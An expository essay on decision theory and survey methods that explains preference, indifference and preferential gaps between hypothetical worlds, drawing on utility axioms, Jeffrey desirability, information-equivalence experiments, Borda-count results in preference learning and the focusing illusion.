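# Preference and indifference judgements between very different hypothetical worlds

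## What it means to prefer, to be indifferent and to be unable to compare

A preference judgement is an answer to the question of which of two outcomes is better, or whether they are equally good. Most such judgements concern everyday choices, such as tea or coffee. Philosophers and economists also ask about whole hypothetical worlds that differ in kind, and researchers now ask language models, the AI systems that produce text, such questions too. A "world" here is a hypothetical outcome that the respondent usually knows only from a sentence or two. A "full world" would be specified in every detail.

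The comparisons can get strange. In *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the poster set a world where peach ice cream is the only food against a world where Shakespeare never existed, with all else equal in both. Standard utility theory assumes that an agent can rank any such pair or else holds the two exactly equal. The poster had no idea how to rank this one, and thought that having no idea was very different from being indifferent. A tamer example is enough to show why the two differ:

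- World A: health workers have eradicated malaria.
- World B: every mammal species that now faces extinction is secure.
- World A+: the same as A, with one extra rural clinic.

In all other respects the three worlds match the present one.

### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

Logicians usually start with one relation, weak preference, and define the others from it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). "A ≽ B" means that the agent holds A to be at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if both hold. If neither holds, the relation is called incomparability, or a preferential gap, which Lederman (2023) writes as A ⋈ B in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*.

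So two yes-or-no questions sort every possible attitude to A and B:

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A | A ≻ B |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B | B ≻ A |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | A ~ B |
| No | No | Preferential gap | A ⋈ B |

Completeness is the assumption that a person can compare any two options, so that A ≽ B or B ≽ A always holds. Someone who is indifferent between two worlds accepts both relations, which is a definite judgement about those worlds. Someone who is unable to compare them accepts neither and has made no such judgement.

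The respondents in the bottom two rows may both say "neither is better", but comparing World A+ with B distinguishes them. The clinic is a plain gain, so A+ ≻ A. If a respondent is indifferent between A and B, transitivity requires her to prefer A+ to B. From A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, it follows that A+ ≽ B. She cannot also hold B ≽ A+, because together with A ≽ B it would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A.

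The small-improvement test, also known as sweetening, checks whether an apparent tie between two options breaks when one of them is improved slightly. Suppose someone is torn between a world where malaria is ended (A) and one where the mammals are saved (B). Adding one clinic to A gives a slightly better world, A+, but the clinic probably wouldn't be enough to make her prefer A+ to B. If it isn't, she prefers A+ to A yet has no preference between either of them and B. Someone indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B, so she isn't indifferent but has a gap in her preferences.

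Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, proposed that if a person is indifferent between two acts, an arbitrarily small bonus attached to either should decide the choice. He wanted a test based on decisions because he distrusted asking people to introspect. He also admitted that the test begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. This difficulty is worse with worlds than with money. A respondent who thinks rural clinics do harm by drawing staff away from hospitals would not see A+ as an improvement, so the tester must establish that A+ ≻ A before the rest of the test means anything.

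If the respondent still reports no preference after the clinic is added to A, she was not indifferent between the original worlds, assuming her preferences are transitive. If she now prefers A with the clinic, much less follows. She may have been indifferent, or she may have had a slight preference for B that she did not report. She may also have been unable to compare the two worlds, but close enough to preferring A that one clinic was enough to decide it.

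A defender of completeness can deny that indifference is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard case: a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent within every neighbouring pair and still prefer the first cup to the last. The respondent may be indifferent between A and B, and between A+ and B, in the same way. This reply keeps completeness but gives up transitivity, and it still doesn't allow a utility number for each world. If A and A+ both had the same number as B, they would have the same number as each other, but she prefers A+ to A.

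In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2022) build the test into their definitions. They start from strict preference and call an agent indecisive between two options if she strictly prefers neither. An indecisive agent is indifferent between A and B only if the options she prefers to A are the same ones she prefers to B. Otherwise, the pair is non-comparable. An option like World A+, which is better than A but not better than B, makes the pair non-comparable.

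### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

People can be unable to compare two options for different reasons. MacIver (2013), in *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2*, gives an example where the reason is ignorance. A poor school of fifty pupils can spend money on teachers or on lunches, and its head cares only about how many pupils get at least one B grade. One teacher and twenty well-fed pupils is obviously better than two teachers and no lunches, but one teacher and no lunches is obviously worse. For some numbers of lunches in between, the head cannot say which option is better.

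Suppose that eight lunches and nine lunches both fall in that stretch. If the head treats "I don't know" as "I don't care", then eight lunches and nine lunches are each as good as the second teacher, so by transitivity they are as good as each other, which is false. A commenter on the post replied that the head could fill the gap by putting probabilities on the grades each budget would produce and comparing the averages. MacIver answered that doing this properly takes more work than just making the decision, and that without more evidence the numbers would be little better than guesses. Both can be right, since the head can't compare the options today but might be able to with better information.

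Other gaps may remain even with more information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some incomplete preferences can be completed in exactly one way, typically because the person lacks information or has not thought the choice through. Others can be completed in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Some cannot be completed at all, most naturally because the advantages on each side cannot be measured on a common scale. In one of its examples, close to the running one, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. The kind of incompleteness in the choice between A and B will depend on the respondent. Someone who has never heard how many children die of malaria may need only that information to form a preference.

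Philosophers disagree about how to explain the hard cases. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes a shared assumption, the Trichotomy Thesis, which says that two items are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Some who accept it, the epistemicists, think that one of the three relations always holds in hard cases but we don't know which. Others who accept it think that sometimes none does. Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, in which two items are comparable although none of the usual three holds. Boot disagrees, and takes the small-improvement argument to support plain incomparability. This dispute is about which item is better, not which one anyone prefers, but the logic is much the same for preferences. Whoever is right, a respondent who regards A and B as on a par neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, so she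 has a preferential gap as defined above.

"Incommensurable" is easily confused with "incomparable". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two values are incommensurable if they lack a common cardinal scale, and two items are incomparable if no positive relation such as "better than" holds between them. Items can be comparable even when their values are incommensurable. For example, a respondent may be sure that A is better than B but be unable to say how many secure species would make up for one country with malaria.

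### What the completeness axiom adds

Completeness matters because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over outcomes and also over lotteries, where a lottery yields one outcome with a known probability and otherwise another. The theorem has four axioms in its usual form:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
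- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other one is worse than B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change their ranking.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth: only the final odds of a lottery matter, not the number of stages in the draw. Other presentations assume this without listing it.

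An agent who satisfies the axioms has a utility function. It assigns each option a number so that she prefers options with higher numbers, and a lottery's number is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. The proof also provides a way to measure these utilities. We can assign 0 to the present world and 1 to a world that combines the gains of A and B, then find the lottery between those two worlds that the agent considers exactly as good as A for certain. If that lottery gives a 70% chance of the combined world, A has utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If the matching chance for B is 40%, B has utility 0.4, so she prefers A.

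The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant gives an equally good function, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. If we multiply by 100 and add 50, A has a utility of 120, B has 90 and the present world has 50. The ratios between differences in utility don't change, so on either scale A improves on the present world 1.75 times as much as B does.

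This method requires a single point of indifference, which someone with incomplete preferences may not have. For example, she may prefer world A to the lottery when the chance of the combined world is under 30%, prefer the lottery when the chance is over 80%, and have no preference between 30% and 80%. Karni and Vierø use the width of such ranges, for gambles with money prizes, to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are. If the other three axioms hold, completeness reduces the range to a single point, so each world can be assigned one number.

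The theory's founders had doubts about assuming that a person can compare any two alternatives. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded, in a remark quoted at the start of Karni and Vierø's paper, that it might be more realistic to allow cases where a person can neither say which alternative he prefers nor call them equally desirable. Savage was somewhat tempted to allow incomparable acts, because people who waver between two acts may be reluctant to call that indifference. But he guessed that doing so would make the theory much less powerful and little more realistic.

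In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, in a passage that Lederman quotes in full. He thought that other axioms also misdescribe real people but can at least be accepted as standards for a rational person, and he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard. He questioned why rationality should require anybody to have a definite view on every possible pair of lotteries. His own theory dropped the axiom, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later replaced the single utility function with a set of them. The best-known defence of the axiom is the money pump, a series of trades that would leave an agent with incomplete preferences worse off.

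His question matters more for worlds than for the small sets of options that economists usually study. It is a modest assumption that a driver has complete preferences over three routes home, but a utility function over all possible states of the universe has to rank every one of them, including the peach ice cream world.

### Three senses of "far apart"

Worlds A and B can be far apart in several senses, and in one of them the distance makes the choice easy. Saying that they are far apart therefore doesn't by itself explain why the choice between them is hard.

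Dissimilarity is how much two options differ in kind, feature by feature. A and A+ are hardly dissimilar because they differ only by a clinic, so comparing them takes no effort even though very little is at stake. A and B are more dissimilar because one offers a health gain and the other a wildlife gain, and neither gain cancels any part of the other.

The value gap is how much better one option is than the other in the agent's own judgement. A large gap makes the options easy to compare, however different they are. A commenter on the LessWrong question makes this point about the ice cream example. They would give up Shakespeare rather than every food except peach ice cream, because Shakespeare is only one writer and those foods are almost all the foods there are. In MacIver's school example, teachers and lunches are equally unlike each other throughout, but the head has trouble choosing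 only in the middle, where the two budgets are close in value. Similarly, A differs in kind from a world in which a single threatened species of bat is secure as much as it differs from B, but most people would presumably not hesitate to choose between them.

Remoteness is how far a world lies from anything the respondent has experienced. Someone in a country without malaria already knows what daily life without it is like, but nobody has lived on peach ice cream alone. A remote world is harder to judge because the respondent has no memory of it and must imagine it. Remoteness does not depend on how much two worlds differ from each other. A world with only peach ice cream and a world with only apricot ice cream are both very remote but nearly the same.

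A respondent who hesitates between very different worlds may not be hesitating only because they are different. Karni and Vierø mention a patient who must choose between a treatment that gives 20 more years of life at 70% quality and one that gives 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5, so the options are close in value by that formula. A patient who hesitates could be responding to this closeness or to the difference in kind. Attributing the hesitation to dissimilarity would require pairs that differ in kind to varying degrees but have the same gap in value, and measuring that gap already requires some way of comparing the options.

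### Reliability and validity

How much we learn from a respondent saying that she prefers world A depends on whether her answer is reliable and valid. Her answer is reliable if she would give it again when asked the same question. It is valid if it measures what the questioner takes it to measure, in this case how she ranks the worlds.

High reliability does not guarantee validity. A respondent who cannot compare A with B at all, but who habitually picks the option about people when she is stuck, will say "A" every time. A questioner who takes this as a preference is mistaken, and repeating the question will not reveal the mistake. Asking about World A+ will not reveal it either if she applies the same habit there. Low reliability is also ambiguous. Someone who is exactly indifferent between A and B but has to name one may choose at random, and so give a different answer next week without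 having changed her mind.

What makes an answer valid depends on what "prefer" means, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two meanings. In one, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another if faced with the choice. In the other, it is a ranking of the options based on the agent's present beliefs and desires. Schwarz gives several reasons why the choice need not reveal the ranking. An agent may be indifferent and pick at random. She may misunderstand the options, like someone who turns down a real banana because they think it is made of wax. The offer can also change what she believes. Anyone who really faced a choice between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano would have to believe that somebody could deliver either, which would greatly change their view of the world.

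The same two meanings lie behind much of the disagreement in the replies to the LessWrong question. One commenter proposed defining preference by what an agent does or says, and counting "can't decide in the time allowed" as indifference. Completeness then holds automatically, since every pair gets some result. The original poster objected that this conflates two different states and causes problems with transitivity, as the school lunches example shows. The commenter's definition is legitimate for choice dispositions, because an agent who has to act will do something. But it cannot show that her ranking is complete, because it counts every gap as indifference by definition. The commenter granted that, under this definition, real agents would violate some of the other axioms.

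### The steps of a judgement

A respondent asked about A and B must do four things before answering, and each can go wrong separately.

1. Fill in the description. "Health workers have eradicated malaria" leaves open how they did it, what it cost and whether the mosquitoes survived. "All else equal" does not close these questions. The LessWrong poster called the phrase totally under-specified and asked where the ice cream comes from.
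2. Imagine the world. The respondent has to form some idea of what the filled-in world would be like, and for whom.
3. Compare. She weighs the worlds against each other, which is where dissimilarity and the value gap come in.
4. Answer. She turns the outcome of the comparison into whatever form the question allows, such as a choice, a rating or a sum of money.

Nobody carries out the first step completely. Savage considered the principle that a person should survey every possible policy for the rest of their life in its smallest details and then choose one once and for all. He called this utterly ridiculous and said people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice they decide within an artificially small world. Savage could give no exact rule for choosing that world and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience. So two respondents with the same values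 can disagree about A and B because one pictured a cheap vaccine and the other pictured insecticide over every wetland in Africa.

The last step can also hide the result of the step before it. The table above has four rows, but a forced choice, a question that the respondent must answer with A or B, allows only two answers. Respondents who are indifferent and respondents with a gap therefore both have to answer "A" or "B". Adding a third option, "equal", lets indifferent respondents report their indifference, but respondents with a gap may well choose it too because no other option fits better.

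## What a short description leaves the respondent to fill in

"Health workers have eradicated malaria" is true of many full worlds, because it leaves the method and much else open. So a respondent who has to judge World A must either somehow combine all the worlds that fit the description or settle on one of them, perhaps without noticing.

### Averaging over the ways a sentence could be true

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way to value such sentences. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the worlds where it is true, with each world weighted by how probable it is if the proposition is true:

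des(A) = Σ_w P(w given A) × des(w)

Here w runs over full worlds, and des(w) is how good the agent thinks w is. Suppose that malaria can end in only two ways. Ending it with a vaccine is worth 100, and ending it with mosquito control that damages the wetlands is worth 40. World B, where the threatened mammals are secure, is worth 80. Two respondents accept all of these numbers but expect different methods:

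| Respondent | Chance of vaccine, given A | Chance of mosquito control, given A | des(A) | des(B) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 | 80 | A |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 | 80 | B |

Ana and Ben have the same values and give opposite answers, so their answers reflect their beliefs as well as their values. Each would be indifferent between the two worlds if they thought the chance of a vaccine was exactly two thirds. A news report about a promising vaccine could change Ben's answer from B to A without changing what he cares about, so a questioner who took his "B" to mean that he cares more about wildlife than Ana does would be wrong.

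The chances in the table are conditional on A being true. Someone who thinks malaria will almost certainly never end still needs a view on how it would end if it did. Such suppositions can be ambiguous. *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* describes a world where Shakespeare never existed. If a respondent adds this to everything she already knows, including that there are copies of *Hamlet* in the library, she should conclude that somebody else wrote it and that the world has lost very little. If she imagines history unfolding differently from 1564, *Hamlet* was never written. Jeffrey's formula uses the first kind of supposition, and the poster presumably had the second in mind.

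What could have happened may matter too. Stefánsson and a co-author extend Jeffrey's theory, starting from the observation that unrealised possibilities often influence how desirable an actual outcome is. A respondent might think worse of the damaged wetlands if a harmless vaccine had been sitting unused. Even a complete list of what happened in World A would not settle its value for her, because she would also need to know what the health workers could have done instead.

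### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage approached the same problem by studying decisions. His theory separates states (what an agent is unsure about) from consequences (what she ends up with). An act assigns a consequence to each state. In a fully detailed model, which he called the grand world, a consequence would settle everything the agent cares about. People actually decide in small worlds, which leave out most of the distinctions between states.

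His illustration was a man deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. How much the man will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if he soon needs the money, so the three options are less certain than they look. A sure consequence in the small world is an uncertain act in the grand world. World A is uncertain in the same way, since it is a gamble between the vaccine and the mosquito control.

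A short description can safely omit details that don't affect how much the respondent values the world. One commenter on the LessWrong question pointed out that a utility function need not depend on every variable that describes the universe, and that nobody cares where each molecule of their ice cream is. The method of eradication does matter, because it changes the value of World A by 60 points. The method can also depend on the act that brings A about. Suppose that, if malaria ends, a vaccine is 95% likely to have been the method if the money went to a vaccine laboratory, but only 10% likely if it went to spraying. Malaria's end is then worth 97 in the first case and 46 in the second, so no single number for "malaria has ended" is right for both decisions.

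Savage also needed constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state, because his theory ranks acts and gets its ranking of consequences by comparing constant acts. Asking whether A is better than B is much like comparing an act that brings about A with one that brings about B, whatever else is true. Constant acts are a central topic of *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*.

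A constant act, which gives the same consequence in every state, makes sense for money, since an agent can receive ten pounds in almost any state. It is harder to apply to worlds. The consequence "malaria has ended" leaves open how it ended, so a respondent who judges it is judging a gamble over the possible ways. Adding detail makes the consequence compatible with fewer states. For example, no act could bring about "a vaccine has ended malaria" in a state where no vaccine works.

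Jeffrey's averages can also be derived within Savage's model. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, hold one act fixed, so that each state determines a consequence. They prove that if a ranking of events by desirability satisfies certain axioms, a probability and a utility together represent it. The value of an event is its expected utility given that it occurs, as in the table above.

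### Preferences over events instead of full worlds

The formula for des(A) starts with full worlds and works up to sentences. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that a theory can do without the full worlds. It can attach desirabilities directly to events, meaning anything that could be true or false, as long as they average correctly whenever an event divides in two. With V for "a vaccine did it", the requirement is:

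des(A) = P(V given A) × des(A and V) + P(not V given A) × des(A and not V)

For Ana this is 88 = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40. The 100 can be an average too, perhaps of a cheap vaccine worth 110 and an expensive one worth 90. She can keep dividing events as long as that is useful, and she never has to reach a description that settles everything.

There are good reasons to prefer this approach. A respondent understands "fewer children die", but she has no idea how to value an arrangement of particles. A utility function over physical worlds would need some way of identifying the children and the pandas in each arrangement, and physicists could disrupt it by discovering a new particle. Some values also depend on an endless history. Suppose Ana cares only whether malaria ever comes back, and values A at 100 if it never does and 40 if it does. Checking a world year by year could never establish that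 it is worth 100, because malaria might return after she stopped. But if she thinks there is a 20% chance that it returns, she can still value A at 88.

Defenders of utility functions reply that "worlds" need not be arrangements of particles, and that the agent can choose a coarser model containing only the things she cares about, such as whether malaria returns. That works if she can say in advance what the model needs to include, but a further fact can always turn out to matter, such as whether the vaccine has a side effect that appears after thirty years. The event-based theory, meanwhile, doesn't explain which events an agent should consider or how she should revise their desirabilities as she learns.

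The event-based theory fits short descriptions better, since they give the respondent only an event to judge. But it still assumes completeness, because if every event has a desirability, she can rank any two. Ana also needs a definite probability for each method of ending malaria, and a respondent who has never thought about how malaria might end may not have one.

### What "all else equal" can mean

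A questioner might try to hold the unstated features constant by adding "all else equal". This often works in daily life. Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant a round table with about the same height, wood, finish and price as the square one, and a furniture shop could easily stock such a pair.

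The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* traces the formal study of preference to Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963. Both read "A is better than B" as a comparison between A without B and B without A. Suppose a respondent prefers, all else equal, malaria gone to malaria present and the mammals secure to the mammals at risk. Then a world with both gains is better than a world with only one, which is better than a world with neither. But these preferences don't rank the two worlds with one gain each, because those worlds differ in both features and each preference applies only when all else is equal. Computer scientists store preferences of this kind in conditional preference networks, and a network containing only these two would leave those worlds unranked.

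The respondent therefore has to compare A and B directly, which makes "all else equal" hard to satisfy. She can assume the same weather and the same number of wars in both, but not that malaria ended in the same way, because in B it hasn't ended. Other features depend on the ones that differ. If fewer children die in A, its population will probably be larger. To keep the populations equal, she has to suppose that births fell or that something else killed people, neither of which the questioner meant to include.

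Hansson (1996), in *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, gives a formal account that leaves room for such choices. It derives preferences between states of affairs, like "malaria has ended", from preferences between alternatives that are complete for the purpose at hand. A function selects the pairs of complete alternatives that are relevant to the comparison. One state of affairs is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every selected pair.

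Suppose the function selects the vaccine world and the mosquito-control world for A ("malaria has ended"), and pairs each with the same world for B ("the mammals are secure"). The respondent values the vaccine world at 100, the mosquito-control world at 40 and the B world at 80. A is better in the first pair and worse in the second, so neither description is at least as good as the other. By definition this is a preferential gap, even though the respondent has a complete ranking of the three worlds. Adding a new clinic worth one point to A would raise its values to 101 and 41, and the gap would remain. The gap arises because the description doesn't say how malaria ended, and learning this would close it.

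"All else equal" can also mean "all else normal". *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) separates the two readings and bases its logic on the "equal" reading. On the "normal" reading, a respondent sets aside unusual ways for malaria to end. Suppose she thinks a vaccine is the normal way and gives it a 60% chance. If she sets the other 40% aside, she values A at 100 and prefers it to B. If she averages over all the cases, as Jeffrey proposed, A is worth 76 and she prefers B. If she requires A to be better than B in every case, she has no preference. A questioner who adds only "all else equal" could get any of these answers.

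### How one stated feature changes beliefs about the others

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, tested what respondents assume about features that a description leaves out. Researchers often describe a scenario in two versions that differ in one feature, and attribute any difference in the answers to that feature. This is justified only if the versions are information equivalent, meaning that each respondent would have the same beliefs about the background whichever version they read. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that only 14% showed any awareness that this condition might not hold.

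In July 2015, they recruited 3,080 Americans for their main experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read about an unnamed country that was six months from having a nuclear bomb. The text described the country, at random, as either a stable democracy or a non-democracy that showed no sign of becoming one. Participants then said whether they would support using force against it.

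Participants also answered questions about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth, main religion, oil reserves and alliance with the United States. The questions were about the situation ten years earlier, to discourage participants from treating these features as effects of democracy. If the two versions were information equivalent, the average answers should have matched.

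In the shortest version of the text, participants who read that the country was a democracy and those who read that it was not differed significantly in how they pictured it on all ten features. Those who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country that traded with the United States and was allied with it, though the text mentioned none of this. Dafoe and colleagues had predicted the pattern from a simple model in which people know roughly which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly. Democracies tend to be richer, so it is reasonable to infer that an unnamed democracy is rich.

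These inferences mattered little for the main finding. Participants were less willing to use force against a democracy in every version of the experiment, including the one that did most to equalise their background beliefs, where the estimated effect was slightly larger. So a failure of information equivalence doesn't show that a conclusion is wrong. Whether it distorts an answer depends on how much the respondent cares about the features she has inferred. In the malaria example, she cares so much about the method that it alone can reverse her ranking.

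The same kind of inference can distort the small-improvement test. Suppose that Ben values the extra clinic in World A+ at one point, but that reading about it also makes him picture doctors giving injections. If this raises his estimate of the chance of a vaccine from 50% to 60%, A+ is worth 0.6 × 101 + 0.4 × 41 = 77, which is seven points more than A. Six of those points come from his changed belief about malaria. If B were worth 75, Ben would switch from B to A+, and a tester who thought the clinic added only one point would wrongly conclude that A and B were almost tied.

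### Whether adding detail solves the problem

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest, telling participants that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news, made no noticeable difference. Like "all else equal", it presumably fails because it tells people to ignore what they know without giving them anything to put in its place.

The next remedy was to state more of the background, so some participants also read about the country's military strength, trade and alliances. Their beliefs about trade, alliances and closely related features such as joint military exercises became more alike across the two versions, though some difference almost always remained. Beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil, which the added text didn't mention, still differed widely.

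The most successful remedy was adding a chance event to the story. Participants read that an officer had shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and the country remained a democracy. Whether the shot killed him had nothing to do with the country's religion or oil, so participants had no reason to infer these from the outcome. For most features, their beliefs differed much less between the two versions than under the other designs. This held even for the features that the detailed text had stated outright.

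Smaller experiments gave similar results. In a study of childcare and promotion, 771 participants read a basic version, and those who learned that their employer subsidised childcare answered every background question about the firm differently from the rest. Another 1,003 read that the firm gave out places by lottery and that they had won or lost. Adding the lottery reduced the differences but didn't remove them. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that losers may have inferred that the firm offered very few places, perhaps as a publicity stunt, while winners may have inferred that it offered many.

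More detail can also make the problem worse. Specifying that the country is in the Middle East might lead participants to draw an even stronger conclusion about its religion from the word "democracy", because democracy and a Muslim majority are more strongly linked there than in the world as a whole.

The same thing can happen with malaria. Suppose Ana initially thinks there is an 80% chance that a vaccine ended malaria in World A and a 20% chance that mosquito control did. Hoping to make World A more definite, the questioner tells her that malaria ended within five years. Ana thinks a vaccine would work this fast with probability 0.2, and mosquito control with probability 0.8. She now considers the two methods equally likely, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. Her value for A falls from 88 to 70, and she switches to B, even though the questioner has told her nothing false and a quicker end to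 malaria sounds like good news.

Stating the method itself would have removed this uncertainty. Detail helps when it settles something that matters to the respondent and that she was unsure about, so the questioner has to know what that is before writing the description. But Dafoe and colleagues note that long descriptions may tire people, and that each added feature makes an implausible combination more likely. For example, nobody has a real case to draw on when picturing a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. A fully described world with only peach ice cream would be far stranger, and a respondent could be badly wrong about what life in it would be like even if she accepted every detail.

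Using a chance event to explain the difference between two worlds has limits too. A story could say that a foundation had money for one project and tossed a coin between malaria and mammals. Respondents would have no reason to picture a richer or more peaceful world in one case than in the other. But they would still have to imagine how malaria ended, because the method is part of what the foundation pays for. Their answers would also apply only to worlds where such a foundation exists. Similarly, participants in the democracy experiment thought the shooting was much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe.

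### What can be learned from many people's answers

Combining the answers of many respondents might seem to average out their different assumptions. The usual method doesn't produce the average one would want, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved. They were studying how developers train chatbots from human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a score û to each option so that differences in score predict the choices:

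P(a chosen over b) = e^û(a) / (e^û(a) + e^û(b))

Hidden context is anything that affects respondents' choices but is unavailable to the fitted model. It could be who the respondent is, her mood, or how she thinks malaria ended. When the respondent is a language model, it could be the other text in the prompt.

The theorem is that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores always rank the options by Borda count, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins against all the options, with a comparison against itself counting as half a win.

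The scores are fitted so that each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing without limit. A higher score means more predicted wins, so an option that wins more must have a higher score, regardless of how much people care about each win.

Suppose that 60% of respondents assume A involves a vaccine and value it at 100, while 40% assume it involves mosquito control and value it at 40. Everyone values B at 80. The average value of A is 76, so B is better on average. But 60% of respondents choose A, which gives A a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55 against 0.45 for B, and the fitted model ranks A higher. This ranking reflects the fact that most people prefer A, but not that the minority's loss of 40 points under A is twice the majority's gain of 20.

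It would be natural to blame this on the majority disagreeing with the average. In another example, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the rankings can differ even when the majority favours the option with the higher average in every pair:

| Option | Value, depending on hidden context | Average value | Share of wins | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of cases, 0 in 40% | 6 | 60% against b, 60% against c | 0.57 |
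| b | 3 in 90% of cases, 1 in 10% | 2.8 | 40% against a, 90% against c | 0.60 |
| c | always 2 | 2 | 40% against a, 10% against b | 0.33 |

Option a has more than twice the average value of b and beats it in 60% of comparisons. But b almost always beats c, and these wins are enough to put b first in the fitted ranking. Without c, a would come first. So the fitted ranking of two worlds can depend on which other worlds the questioner asked about.

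The two rankings agree if hidden context adds random variation to each option's value independently, with the same spread for every option and no very unusual distribution. This might be roughly true of two brands of tea, but it is unlikely for very different worlds, because some descriptions leave much more open than others. "Malaria has ended" covers outcomes 60 points apart, while "the same as today with one extra clinic" covers hardly any range.

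A better way of fitting the scores can't solve this in general. Suppose A is always worth 0, and B is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability. B is better by 1 point on average. If B is instead worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, it is worse by 1 point on average. In both cases, half of the respondents choose B. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

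Researchers can sometimes detect that hidden context is affecting judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a spread of scores to each option instead of a single score, using comparisons of chatbot responses. Some labels recorded which response was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness, and 77% when all were about harm. When both kinds were mixed and unmarked, the figure fell to 53%. The researchers had made the effect easier to find by relabelling half of the data so that the user's request wouldn't indicate which standard applied. A wide spread also isn't enough to identify the hidden context.

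For hypothetical worlds, a more direct approach is to ask respondents what they assumed. In the example above, everyone who pictured a vaccine chose A and everyone who pictured mosquito control chose B, so researchers could explain the whole disagreement by asking one extra question about the method. Asking that question might influence respondents' choices. Dafoe and colleagues randomized the order of their questions about background beliefs and the use of force, and detected no relevant effect of the order.

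## Judging worlds one has never lived in

Even if a questioner specified every fact about the peach ice cream world, a respondent would still have to work out what it would be like to live there and what she would care about after living there for a while.

In psychology, an affective forecast is a prediction of how one will feel in a future or imagined situation. These forecasts matter more for judging some worlds than others. A respondent may value the secure mammal species in World B for their own sake, whether or not anyone's life feels different. But part of the value of World A is that people no longer suffer bouts of malaria, and a respondent who has never had the disease must imagine what those bouts are like.

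### The focusing illusion

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, compared what people expect of life in another place with what its residents report. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in southern California. Some students, chosen at random, rated their own lives. The others rated the life of a student who shared their values and interests but attended another of the universities. Both groups rated life overall and eleven aspects of it on a scale from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied).

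These are some of the differences between the regions, adjusted for demographics. A positive number favours California:

| Aspect | Students' ratings of their own lives | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

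Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but students in both expected Californians to be more satisfied. They correctly thought that Californians liked their climate much more, but wrongly thought that this would make much difference to satisfaction with life as a whole. Students also rated climate as more important to someone in the other region (3.28 on a five-point scale) than to someone in their own (3.06). California's predicted advantage in overall satisfaction disappeared once the analysis controlled for how satisfied students expected people to be with the winter weather.

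Schkade and Kahneman describe a focusing illusion, in which people who attend to one part of a thing give that part too much weight when they judge the whole. A student in Ohio who imagines living in Los Angeles thinks about the sunshine, because that is what would be different, while a student who already lives there presumably spends most of the day thinking about work and friends.

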